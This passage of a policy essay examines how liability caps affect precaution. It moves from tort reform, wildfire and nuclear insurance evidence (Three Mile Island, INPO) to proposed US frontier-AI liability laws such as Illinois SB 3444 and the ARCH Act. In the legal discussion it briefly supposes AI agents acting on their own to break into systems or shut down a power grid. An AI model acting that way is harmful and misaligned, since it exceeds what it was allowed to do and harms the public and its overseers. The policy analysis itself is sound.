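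Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, studied a much wider range of accidents, comparing death rates across states from 1981 to 2000 as states limited lawsuits in different ways. They estimated that the reforms prevented 24,000 accidental deaths, not counting motor vehicle accidents. The country had close to a million such deaths in those years, so this is a reduction of roughly 2.5 percent. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were among the reforms that seemed to save lives, possibly because lower liability costs make medicines, medical care and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them.

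The same two economists, Rubin and Shepherd, got a different answer when they studied road deaths. In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), they estimated that the reforms caused about 7,500 additional deaths. Requiring stronger evidence before a court can award punitive damages seemed to reduce other accidental deaths but increase road deaths. Reducing awards to victims who had already received money from their own insurers seemed to do the opposite. These reversals may have good explanations, but they could also be a sign that states adopting a reform differed in other ways from states that did not, and that the estimated effects came from those differences rather than from the law.

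In *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005), Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against limits on lawsuits, dismissed an early version of the work on accidental deaths as "junk science". The group has an obvious interest in the result, but the estimate still warrants caution. Researchers disagree about whether liability makes people more careful even for ordinary car accidents, which are common enough to provide plenty of data. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, describes the evidence from nearly a dozen attempts to answer that question as mixed.

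### Wildfires and too much precaution

Electric utilities in the American West face such large liability that they may take some precautions too often. Their power lines have started several deadly fires. California's courts apply inverse condemnation, a doctrine that makes a utility strictly liable for damage its lines do to other people's property. Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026) traces the rule for private utilities to two appeals court decisions that treated them like public agencies, and argues that the rule probably distorts the utilities' decisions.

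The clearest example is shutting off power in dangerous weather. This keeps the lines from starting a fire, but customers bear most of the cost, such as spoiled food and closed businesses. *Playing with Fire*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates that shutoffs usually cost the public more than they save unless they affect few customers. Shutoffs can still make financial sense for the utility.

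The basic economic model assumes that a company pays for its own precautions. If other people pay, full liability can produce too much precaution, and a cap might lead to better decisions. Requiring a utility to compensate customers for lost power would also address the problem without reducing what fire victims could collect.

Stanford Law School's *The Laws That Hold Utilities Liable for Wildfires are Changing* (2025) reports that the fear of bankruptcy from wildfire liability has made it harder to borrow and attract investors, even for utilities that have never started a major fire. The fear is reasonable, since this liability helped bankrupt Pacific Gas & Electric in California, and utilities in Oregon and Hawaii have since incurred liabilities of several billion dollars.

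Western states have begun to reconsider these rules, but there seems to be no study yet of whether limiting a utility's liability leads to more fires. Such a study may soon be possible, because power lines start small fires often enough for researchers to count them, and utilities in neighboring states face similar weather under different laws. Researchers can also directly observe some precautions, such as a utility's decisions about which lines to shut off on which days. Malloy (2023) used California's shutoffs to study how liability affects precaution.

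### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the size of the accident, its probability and the limit on what a company pays. The subject, who typically plays the company, receives a sum of money and can spend some of it on making an accident less likely. The subject then pays any damages and keeps the rest.

There have been few of these experiments. Guerra and Parisi see this as one reason there is so little evidence on precaution, along with the difficulty of observing precautions in ordinary life. They also point out that most experiments compare liability rules, such as strict liability and negligence. Only a few vary how much of the damage the company can pay.

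In one of the few laboratory experiments, French economists found that subjects invested about as much in safety when their company could not cover the full damage as when it could. Theory predicted this for the amounts at stake, because even the smaller loss was enough to justify the investment. But subjects invested more than the theory predicted when they faced no liability, and imposing liability changed their behavior less than it predicted.

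In another French experiment, subjects had limited liability for a technological disaster. They invested heavily in preventing it when they knew its probability, and less when they did not. If managers behave the same way, limited liability could do more harm in a new industry, where nobody yet knows how likely an accident is, than in an old one. The first reactor owners faced this uncertainty in 1957.

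People may also obey the law for reasons other than money. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which subjects could gain by exposing strangers to possible losses. The experiment compared no law with strict liability and negligence, and tested each rule when enforced perfectly and when enforced too weakly to deter a selfish person. Liability made people more considerate of others, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. A company with capped liability is still legally responsible for an accident, so it might take more care than its expected damages alone would justify. This is less clear for a large company, where the person who skips a precaution may never think about the strangers it protects.

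Some experiments concern accidents for which several companies share responsibility, as at Macondo. *Efficiency of sharing liability rules* considers firms that pollute the same river, some of which cannot pay their share. Related experimental work found that making each company liable for the whole harm works best if all of them can pay. If one cannot, making each company pay only its own share works better, because a solvent company's bill then does not depend on the other companies' finances.

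Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the decisions that matter most for catastrophes. A subject can lose only a small amount, usually the experimenter's money, and the accident has to be likely enough to happen during a session. An executive, by contrast, may be deciding whether to spend $20 million to guard against a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin.

### Why nobody has measured the nuclear cap's effect

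*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014), the best statistical study of incentives and reactor safety, examines changes in ownership. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors also generated more electricity.

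Hausman explains that a company selling electricity at market prices loses revenue whenever its reactor shuts down, so its managers gain by avoiding safety incidents. The reactor sales did not change the liability cap, however. Hausman's results are therefore evidence that reactor owners respond to their own losses, but they do not show how owners respond to losses that fall on other people. The safety data also come from ordinary operation, since no American reactor melted down during the period.

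Serious reactor accidents are too rare for researchers to compare accident rates with and without a liability cap. Suppose a cap doubles each reactor's yearly chance of a large radiation release, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 230,000 reactor-years without the cap and as many with it. They would expect about 23 large releases in the first group and 46 in the second. America's 95 reactors would take about 2,400 years to provide the data for each group.

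Minor incidents, which researchers could count instead, are an unreliable guide to catastrophic risk. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, its crew had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. The precautions that prevent falls and crushed fingers differ from those that prevent blowouts, and a liability cap of many millions of dollars would not affect a company's incentive to prevent small accidents.

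A more promising approach would be to observe precautions directly, as Dubin and Rothwell did when they recorded how quickly utilities installed new safety displays. But researchers would still need to compare reactors under different liability rules, and every large American reactor has the same cap. Congress has also changed the cap for all of them at once, so any effect is hard to separate from the effects of new regulations or a recent accident.

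In the mid-1980s, Congress considered but did not pass a bill that might have solved this problem. According to Dubin and Rothwell, it would have let the NRC set lower retrospective premiums for some reactors, based on their size, location and other hazards. Researchers could then have compared how quickly owners with different premiums installed the same equipment.

The offshore oil cap is about as hard to study, because it too has been the same for every well. Researchers could compare wells off Louisiana, which copied the federal cap, with wells off Texas, where state law allowed uncapped claims. But a large spill can cross state lines, so a company drilling off Louisiana might still have to pay under Texas law.

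### Which results apply to catastrophes

The studies of aircraft and tort reform are the least useful for judging the nuclear and oil caps, because the potential victims of a nuclear or oil accident can do almost nothing to prevent it. A pilot can decide not to fly at night, but a family living near a reactor cannot inspect its cooling system, and a fishing crew in the Gulf cannot test an oil well's cement. The family and the crew can reduce their losses somewhat, for instance by moving away or buying insurance, but making them bear more of an accident's cost would produce little additional safety.

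Akey and Appel's results apply better, because neighbors usually can't prevent a factory's pollution either, and many of the parent companies could have paid for it. Their study is the best evidence that limiting a rich company's losses can make it drop expensive precautions, even when it is still regulated.

The effect on catastrophic risks could be smaller or larger than the 5 to 9 percent found for pollution. Managers who never imagine a disaster will take the same precautions with or without a cap. For managers who do consider one, a cap may remove much more of the incentive to take precautions than the Bestfoods ruling did. The cleanups behind that ruling cost $43 million on average, while a severe reactor accident could cause damage tens of billions of dollars above the nuclear cap.

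The finding that small companies left the industry in Texas is easier to apply to other industries, because their departure did not depend on managers weighing small probabilities. Companies that could not get or afford a bond had to leave. A similar requirement would probably remove some judgment-proof companies from any dangerous business.

Whether an insurance requirement removed only the careless companies would depend on the insurers. In Texas, insurers could judge a driller by its past record, and they risked at most $250,000 on most companies. Insurers would not offer anything close to full cover for reactors or deepwater wells, so requiring full cover there would have excluded careful companies as well as careless ones.

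## How insurers, regulators and the operators' own losses affected reactor safety

Reactor owners always had reasons besides liability to take precautions. An accident could destroy their own plant. Insurers could inspect the plant and charge more if they found problems, other owners could press for improvements, and the NRC could shut the plant down. If these pressures were strong enough, a low liability cap may have done little harm to safety.

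### What Three Mile Island cost its owner

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is the best American evidence on what an owner stands to lose. One of the plant's two reactors partly melted, but little radiation escaped. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This included living expenses for evacuated families and lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times as much. (Published totals include $973 million and, in Three Mile Island Alert's *Bailout Bonanza* (2024), by a local campaign group, $987 million.)

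The plant's owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), also had to buy electricity to replace what the two reactors had produced. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, put the cost at $233 million in the first year (GAO, 1980). It expected the cost to be about $325 million in 1980 and to stay at that level until the reactors returned to service. The NRC kept even the undamaged reactor shut until October 1985. At the GAO's projected rate, replacement power would have cost about $2 billion by then, twice as much as the cleanup.

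GPU had $5 billion in assets, but the accident put it "on the brink of insolvency", according to GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed to Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island*. Early estimates put the cleanup and repairs at $420 million to $450 million. By September 1981 the estimate for the cleanup had risen to about $1.03 billion, with $570 million of it expected to be unfunded at the end of the year (GAO, 1981).

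### How state regulators divided the bill

State regulators set the prices GPU's companies could charge, so they decided how much of the loss customers would bear. Regulators in Pennsylvania and New Jersey removed both reactors from the rate base, the investment on which a utility may earn a return, so GPU lost its earnings on the undamaged reactor as well as the damaged one. Two of its three electric companies could no longer sell long-term bonds.

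For the first year, customers paid only a small part of the cost of replacement power, and GPU's companies borrowed from a group of 45 banks to keep going. In May 1980 the regulators raised prices to cover replacement power but not the interest on those loans. Dubin and Rothwell report that customers did not have to contribute to the cleanup until after the undamaged reactor restarted.

There was a case for making customers pay more. GPU's officials said nuclear power had saved customers nearly $1 billion in fuel since 1969, and the regulators needed a solvent company to supply electricity to about 4 million people. The regulators accepted responsibility for keeping GPU's companies viable but urged the federal government to help. Pennsylvania's governor proposed dividing the cleanup costs among the utility industry, the federal government, GPU and its customers, and the two states, according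 to GAO's *The Cleanup Effort at Three Mile Island*.

The accident partly supports the Supreme Court's argument from the year before that a utility might suffer the largest damages itself. GPU's losses were many times the public's claims, and its shareholders bore a painful share of them. But customers, taxpayers and other utilities also bore some of the losses, and GPU's managers could not have known in advance how the losses would be divided.

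Passing costs to customers does not necessarily weaken precaution, because utilities can pass on the cost of safety equipment too. In Dubin and Rothwell's simulation, the utility paid 20 percent of the cost of replacement power and 10 percent of the cost of new safety systems, and customers paid the rest. If customers had paid a smaller share of the safety spending, the utility might have had too little reason to invest.

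The Court's argument is weakest for harm outside the plant. GPU's own losses would have been about the same if the containment building had failed and people nearby had lost their homes, so those losses gave GPU little reason to pay for a stronger building.

Owners now carry more insurance against their own losses than GPU did. After the accident, the NRC began requiring them to insure against the cost of cleaning up the site, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion. Prices have more than doubled since GPU's cleanup ended, so this would cover less than half the cost of a similar cleanup today. By the 1980s utilities could also insure against the cost of replacement power, but this insurance paid nothing for the first 26 weeks and stopped after two years. Insurance against an owner's own losses helps it finish the cleanup, but creates moral hazard unless the insurer monitors the plant.

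### Inspections and premiums

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells reactor owners their liability insurance, has a financial reason to monitor plant safety. Its member companies kept 66 percent of the risk on each policy in 2019, up from 31 percent in 1998, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that the pool's engineers regularly inspect plants and share their reports and recommendations with the owners.

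The insurers set a basic premium for each reactor and adjust it for the plant's record. In the 1980s they looked at radiation exposure, compliance with regulations, significant events and the condition of the containment. A good record could reduce the premium by up to 20 percent, and a bad one could raise it by up to 30 percent. The average premium was then about $800,000 a year, so a plant with the worst rating would pay about $400,000 a year more than one with the best.

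That is very little money for a utility. Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of replacing one reactor's power at $510 million a year, so $400,000 would buy about seven hours of replacement power. Utilities could also usually charge their customers for the premium. A plant's size and location affect its premium more than its safety record does, and the owner can't change either after building the reactor.

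Premium refunds add little incentive to prevent accidents, because they depend on losses across the whole industry, and an owner that prevents an accident shares the benefit with all the others. The refunds come from a reserve that holds about three-quarters of each premium. In 2018 the insurers returned $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008.

Even when the premium does not influence an owner, an inspector could still do so by telling senior managers about a problem that their staff had missed or hidden. The insurers could also threaten to withdraw cover. Every owner of a large reactor now relies on American Nuclear Insurers to meet the legal insurance requirement, so losing its policy would be much more serious than paying a surcharge. It is unclear whether the insurers have used that threat to obtain safety improvements.

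Gudgel's research suggests that the insurers can tell which plants are safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports Gudgel's finding that the insurers' ratings correlate with NRC reports and with the industry's own safety index. Some of the correlation with NRC reports is automatic, because the insurers consider a plant's regulatory record when they rate it. The finding also doesn't show that a poor rating leads an owner to improve.

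Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also credits nuclear insurers with better forecasts than the government's. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's leading study had estimated once in 20,000, and a 1992 review found the insurers' figure more accurate. But American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate, there would have been about ten. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers had been too pessimistic.

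Gudgel's *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022) concludes that insurance can improve safety at companies using new technologies. The dissertation compares nuclear power with pollution and with cybersecurity in health care. Its new database covers more than 5,600 security breaches at health care organizations, so the database can't show how much insurance improved reactor safety.

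### The owners' stake in one another's safety

Retrospective premiums give every reactor owner a financial interest in the safety of every other reactor. Suppose each of the 95 reactors in the scheme has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that exhausts the pool. After such an accident, a company with one reactor would owe $165.9 million. Its own reactor adds about $1,700 a year to its expected payments, and the other 94 add about $156,000. An organization that made all the reactors safer would reduce the company's expected payments far more than the company could by making only its own reactor safer.

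Reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Shared premiums, which Congress had introduced in 1975, did not lead them to do so. The most an owner could owe at the time was $5 million per reactor. Owners had more to fear from the public, which might demand the closure of every reactor after another accident. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other utility executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

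The owners' financial ties are now stronger. The maximum retrospective premium is more than thirty times as high in nominal dollars, and the owners jointly own another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It is the only company selling the cleanup insurance that the NRC requires, and in 2019 it took on 27 percent of the risk under American Nuclear Insurers' policies. It requires the utilities it insures to belong to INPO, so it supports INPO's inspections even though INPO sells no insurance.

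### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

INPO sends teams to examine a plant's staff performance, equipment condition, procedures and management. It had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010, an average of more than 16 per plant. It also runs training programs and tells owners about accidents and near misses at other plants.

INPO puts pressure on companies mainly by embarrassing them. At a yearly meeting, its president showed the chief executives INPO's grades for each company's plants, from one (best) to five (worst). The best companies received plaques, while the worst faced a frank discussion of their problems. One executive described this as "management by embarrassment" to Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account of INPO. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the description at length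 and consider the method very effective.

INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the language so tactful that he suspected the inspectors were holding back because executives worried about what might happen if the reports were too frank. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Its chief executive said in 2010 that the change had made discussions more candid. The change also made INPO harder for outsiders to check, which is a serious drawback in an organization whose board consists of executives from the companies it inspects.

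The best-known example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO found that managers would not enforce proper standards and that headquarters did not support the necessary changes. A year later it found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the next review was still poor. An industry panel then criticized the senior managers so harshly that the board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

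Philadelphia Electric was also under pressure from the NRC, which had ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO shared its unheeded warnings with both the NRC and the company's board. Peach Bottom is good evidence that other owners can help remove bad managers, but it does not show they could have done so without a regulator able to keep the plant closed.

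### What happened to safety

American reactors became more reliable after 1979. Taylor and Wolak cite a study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown was already falling as plants gained experience and fell faster after Three Mile Island. Reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

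The risk of unplanned shutdowns fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This could be due to pressure from INPO, which pushes poor performers hardest, or from the NRC, which also monitors them most closely. Some plants would have improved anyway after a period of unusually poor performance.

In the same years, the NRC also tightened its rules, and the industry's research institute developed common safety guidelines. Companies with several plants bought reactors from utilities with only one or two, so more experienced operators took over. Some states began paying utilities more when their reactors ran well. No group of American reactors stayed outside INPO for comparison, so its separate effect can only be inferred. There is good evidence that routine operation improved, but not that the risk of catastrophe fell.

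Owners' interest in keeping a reactor running does not always favor safety. Taylor and Wolak point out that electricity prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when a reactor's running costs were about $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, so its owner might delay a prudent shutdown. Hausman found that safety improved at reactors sold to companies that earned market prices, which is reassuring about ordinary operation but does not rule out a rare unsafe decision during a price spike.

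### How much federal regulation did

Federal regulation probably did more for reactor safety than insurance premiums. In 2012 the NRC had a budget of about $1 billion and some 4,000 employees, though it also oversaw other users of radioactive material. American Nuclear Insurers collected about $113 million in premiums in 2017. After setting aside the reserve, it had about $27 million left for inspections, administration, taxes, brokers' commissions and profit, so it can't have paid for anything close to the NRC's level of supervision.

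The NRC can also require, as a condition of operating, precautions that mainly protect the neighbors, such as a containment building and an emergency plan. For these precautions, regulation can substitute for liability more directly than an insurer's surcharge can.

But licensing had not prevented Three Mile Island, and the NRC cannot write a rule for everything that goes wrong in a control room. INPO's inspectors can criticize weak leadership or poor habits even when a plant complies with every rule. Some commentators think the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards. The two organizations depend on each other. Operators take INPO's warnings more seriously because the NRC can close a plant, and the NRC can concentrate on fewer problems if INPO corrects the rest.

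This combination makes it plausible that the liability cap had only a small effect on the precautions that American reactor owners took after 1979. Higher liability might still have led them to take some worthwhile precautions that neither the NRC nor INPO demanded.

### Offshore drilling in 2010

Offshore oil drilling also had a liability cap, but its outside supervision was much weaker than nuclear power's. Earth Track's *Liability reform and oil spills*, written after Deepwater Horizon, compares the two industries because both have rare but devastating accidents and caps set by Congress. The government's penalties for breaking offshore rules in all of 2009 totaled less than the cost of running the Deepwater Horizon for one day. The NRC, by contrast, kept GPU's undamaged reactor closed for six and a half years.

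Other drilling companies did not owe a retrospective premium if BP caused a spill. BP's partners in the Macondo well did have billions of dollars at stake, far more than any reactor owner would owe for another company's accident. But they left BP to run the well, and their stake did not prevent the failures there. A company's financial interest in another's safety does little to improve it unless that company inspects the work and can change it.

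An oil industry version of INPO would also have had more trouble getting its members to share information. Drilling companies compete for leases and have technical secrets to protect, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost little by sharing what they knew. Like the utilities, though, drillers suffer for one another's accidents. After the 2010 Macondo spill, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, even for companies that had no involvement in the well. The following year the industry set up its own Center for Offshore Safety.

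The nuclear industry had been just as slow to organize. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood what was happening reduced the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later. Reactor owners already had retrospective premiums and a federal safety regulator, but they did not yet have an organization to make sure that plants learned from each other's near misses.

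## What the proposed laws on frontier AI liability would do

Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on the safety of frontier AI models, but neither they nor Congress has limited what a developer must pay after a catastrophe. The proposals now before legislators range from complete immunity to unlimited strict liability. How much compensation victims would lose under a law limiting liability depends on what they could win without it.

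### What victims can claim now

People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer under ordinary state law, usually for negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. A victim would then have to show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model. This is difficult while developers and courts are still working out what reasonable care means.

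Victims may also claim that a model was a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the court let such a claim proceed and ruled that a chatbot app could count as a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. It did not decide that the company was liable. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (2026), so judgment-proof defendants are already a practical problem in this industry.

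The law is least settled for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own through websites, accounts and other software. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A negligence claim does not require intent, but the victim still has to show who was careless. It could be the developer, the business that deployed the agent or the user who gave it the task, and courts have few precedents for dividing the blame (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

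A developer that took reasonable care therefore has fairly good protection already. It may still lose a product liability case, or a negligence case that a court decides wrongly, and it will have legal costs even if it wins. But a shield against negligence claims would mainly benefit careless developers.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the best-known proposed liability shield, on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is titled, a developer that meets certain conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms". The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

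A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused the harm, or materially enabled it, in one of two ways:

- Somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it.

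The shield would apply if an agent shut down a power grid by itself, but not if criminals directed a model to help them do it, because humans would be involved and no such weapon would be. So in the second category, the bill protects developers exactly when victims have no human attacker to sue.

Unlike a cap, the shield in SB 3444 removes all liability once the harm is large enough. Suppose a careless developer's AI agent, acting alone, does $1.2 billion of property damage, and a better shutdown system would have held the damage to $800 million. With full liability, the system would have saved the developer $400 million. With a $1 billion cap, it would have saved the developer $200 million. Under SB 3444, the developer owes nothing for the larger accident and $800 million for the smaller one, so the system would have cost the developer $800 million.

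Developers are unlikely to plan for an accident so close to the threshold. The more serious problem is that a developer would face no liability for any larger covered accident, whether it killed 100 people or 100,000. This shield would weaken the incentive to make catastrophes less likely even more than a low cap does, leaving only the developer's other losses and the risk of failing to meet the shield's conditions as reasons for precaution.

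### What a developer would have to do

The first condition is that the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless, would keep the protection unless a court decided that its conduct amounted to recklessness. The Oil Pollution Act is stricter, because an oil company loses its cap for gross negligence or for breaking a safety rule that would have prevented the spill.

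The developer must also publish a safety and security protocol that summarizes how it tests for critical harms, what level of risk leads it to act, what safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased models from theft. For each model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes the test results and what it did about the risks it found. It can redact trade secrets and security details from both documents.

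The developer writes its own protocol, and the bill sets no minimum standard of safety. For example, the protocol must state "whether and how" outsiders will help assess the risks, so a developer could state that they will not. The developer must have followed the protocol before it released the model, but the wording does not clearly require it to keep following it afterwards. A developer may skip both documents for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee that the model's abilities or risks will differ materially from those of one it has already evaluated.

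No official would have to approve the documents, though a court might examine them after a disaster, when the developer invoked the shield. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code for AI models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The federal route is the bill's best feature, because experts outside the company could examine a model for cyber and biological risks. But the bill does not make the protection depend on what they find.

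Another provision treats a developer as complying with the Act if it complies with another state's substantially similar safety framework. California already requires large developers to publish one. If a court accepted compliance with that framework as enough for the shield, a developer might gain immunity in Illinois just by following California law, and Illinois would get no extra precaution.

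The bill provides no money for victims. The nuclear law limits what they can collect, but it also gives them a large pool of insurance and premiums to collect from. After a disaster covered by SB 3444, they would have to find someone else to sue or hope for public help. (Victims in other states might still sue there, since an Illinois law would not usually control another state's courts.)

### Support, opposition and the bill's fate

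OpenAI backed SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. PPC Land describes this as a change of strategy, because OpenAI had mostly opposed restrictive bills before and was now supporting one that critics considered unusually permissive. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who heads the company's relations with U.S. state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). That overstates the bill, which leaves developers liable for smaller accidents, reckless conduct and many attacks by humans, but it fairly describes how the bill would treat a merely careless developer after the worst accidents.

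Anthropic opposed the bill even though the shield would have protected it too. It competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more safety-conscious company, so it had something to gain from opposing the bill publicly. But its opposition weakens any claim that the industry cannot operate without this protection. By contrast, the two leading reactor makers both told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they needed protection.

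The bill stalled after the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action recorded on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Once the legislature's term ends in January 2027, supporters would need to introduce a new bill. On June 2 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision.

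Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework but gives them no liability shield in return. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Outside audits, which SB 3444 would not have required, become mandatory in 2028.

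MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the state attorney general can enforce SB 315, as with the similar laws in California and New York. Victims therefore cannot sue a developer simply for violating SB 315, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The safety plans that developers publish may help them, because a developer that ignored its own plan will find it harder to persuade a jury that it was careful.

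Now that Illinois has enacted SB 315, it gets safety reports without granting a liability shield. This also undermines the best argument for SB 3444, which was that the state would get the reports in exchange for the shield.

### Certification in California

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given developers some legal protection for AI models certified by private bodies. The attorney general would have licensed these bodies to set safety standards and certify models that met them. Early versions of the bill made certification a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A softer version presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but let the victim try to rebut that presumption.

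A presumption would weaken victims' claims much less than the Illinois shield, SB 3444, would. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the certificate would mainly make that harder. Unlike SB 3444, it would also give developers a reason to meet standards set by someone else.

The weakness is the certifiers' incentives. A developer would choose and pay its certifier, and could move to a more lenient one. American Nuclear Insurers loses money if a reactor it has inspected causes an accident, but a certifier would not have to pay for a disaster caused by a model it had approved. It could lose its reputation and its license. That risk might be enough to keep certifiers strict if the attorney general's staff could recognize a bad one before an accident, but to do so they would need much of the expertise that the state hoped to find in the private bodies.

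California did not enact SB 813 in 2025. The legislature's two-year session ended in August 2026, and any bill still unfinished at that point has to start again.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when their AI makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer, engineer or financial adviser, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish a description of the model's abilities and limits and the main instructions that shape its behavior, and must warn professionals about known failures. Lummis's office said existing rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools, according to NBC News. The bill gives no immunity for reckless or willful misconduct.

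The client could still sue the professional, who usually carries insurance and can check the AI's work. This makes sense for a contract mistake that any lawyer should notice, but less sense for a subtle flaw that affects thousands of engineers' calculations at once, since only the developer could have fixed it. The bill addresses everyday professional errors, not weapons or runaway agents, so it would matter for a catastrophe only in unusual cases, such as a flaw that led many engineers to approve unsafe structures.

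Congress has not passed the RISE Act. The bill and the other federal bills described here will lapse if they do not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has made the strongest proposal in the other direction. Its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no limit on damages. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and the bill would put frontier AI in the same category.

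Its definition of catastrophic harm resembles the one in SB 3444, but the result is almost the opposite. The definition covers 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage can accumulate over twelve months, which means that many small accidents could together reach a threshold. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly. Below these thresholds, ordinary law would continue to apply.

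In the example of the $1.2 billion accident, the shutdown system would save the developer at least $400 million under this bill. It could save more, because victims of the $800 million accident might have to prove negligence, while victims of the larger one would not.

The bill would hold only developers strictly liable. Businesses that deploy a model, cloud providers and ordinary users would be exempt from the new rule, though victims could still sue them under other laws. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer would have to recover the others' shares. If the others were bankrupt, a developer that could pay would bear the whole loss.

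The bill would also void any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a developer's liability under the Act. A similar contract shifted most of Transocean's pollution costs to BP. Under the bill, developers could no longer make customers agree to pay for the harm a model caused as a condition of using it. But an insurance policy is also a contract to cover someone else's liability, so the clause as written could void a developer's own insurance. This is presumably a drafting mistake that legislators would need to correct.

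Developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy) would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. They cannot withdraw the copies or see what people do with them, so they have to take nearly all their precautions before publication, and the most effective precaution may be not to publish. Kahn lists possible damage to open-source AI as a disadvantage of strict liability, along with the risk that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses.

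The ARCH Act requires no insurance and creates no fund, so it would do little to make a judgment-proof developer careful or to compensate its victims. It defines frontier developers by computing and abilities, without considering whether they could pay damages.

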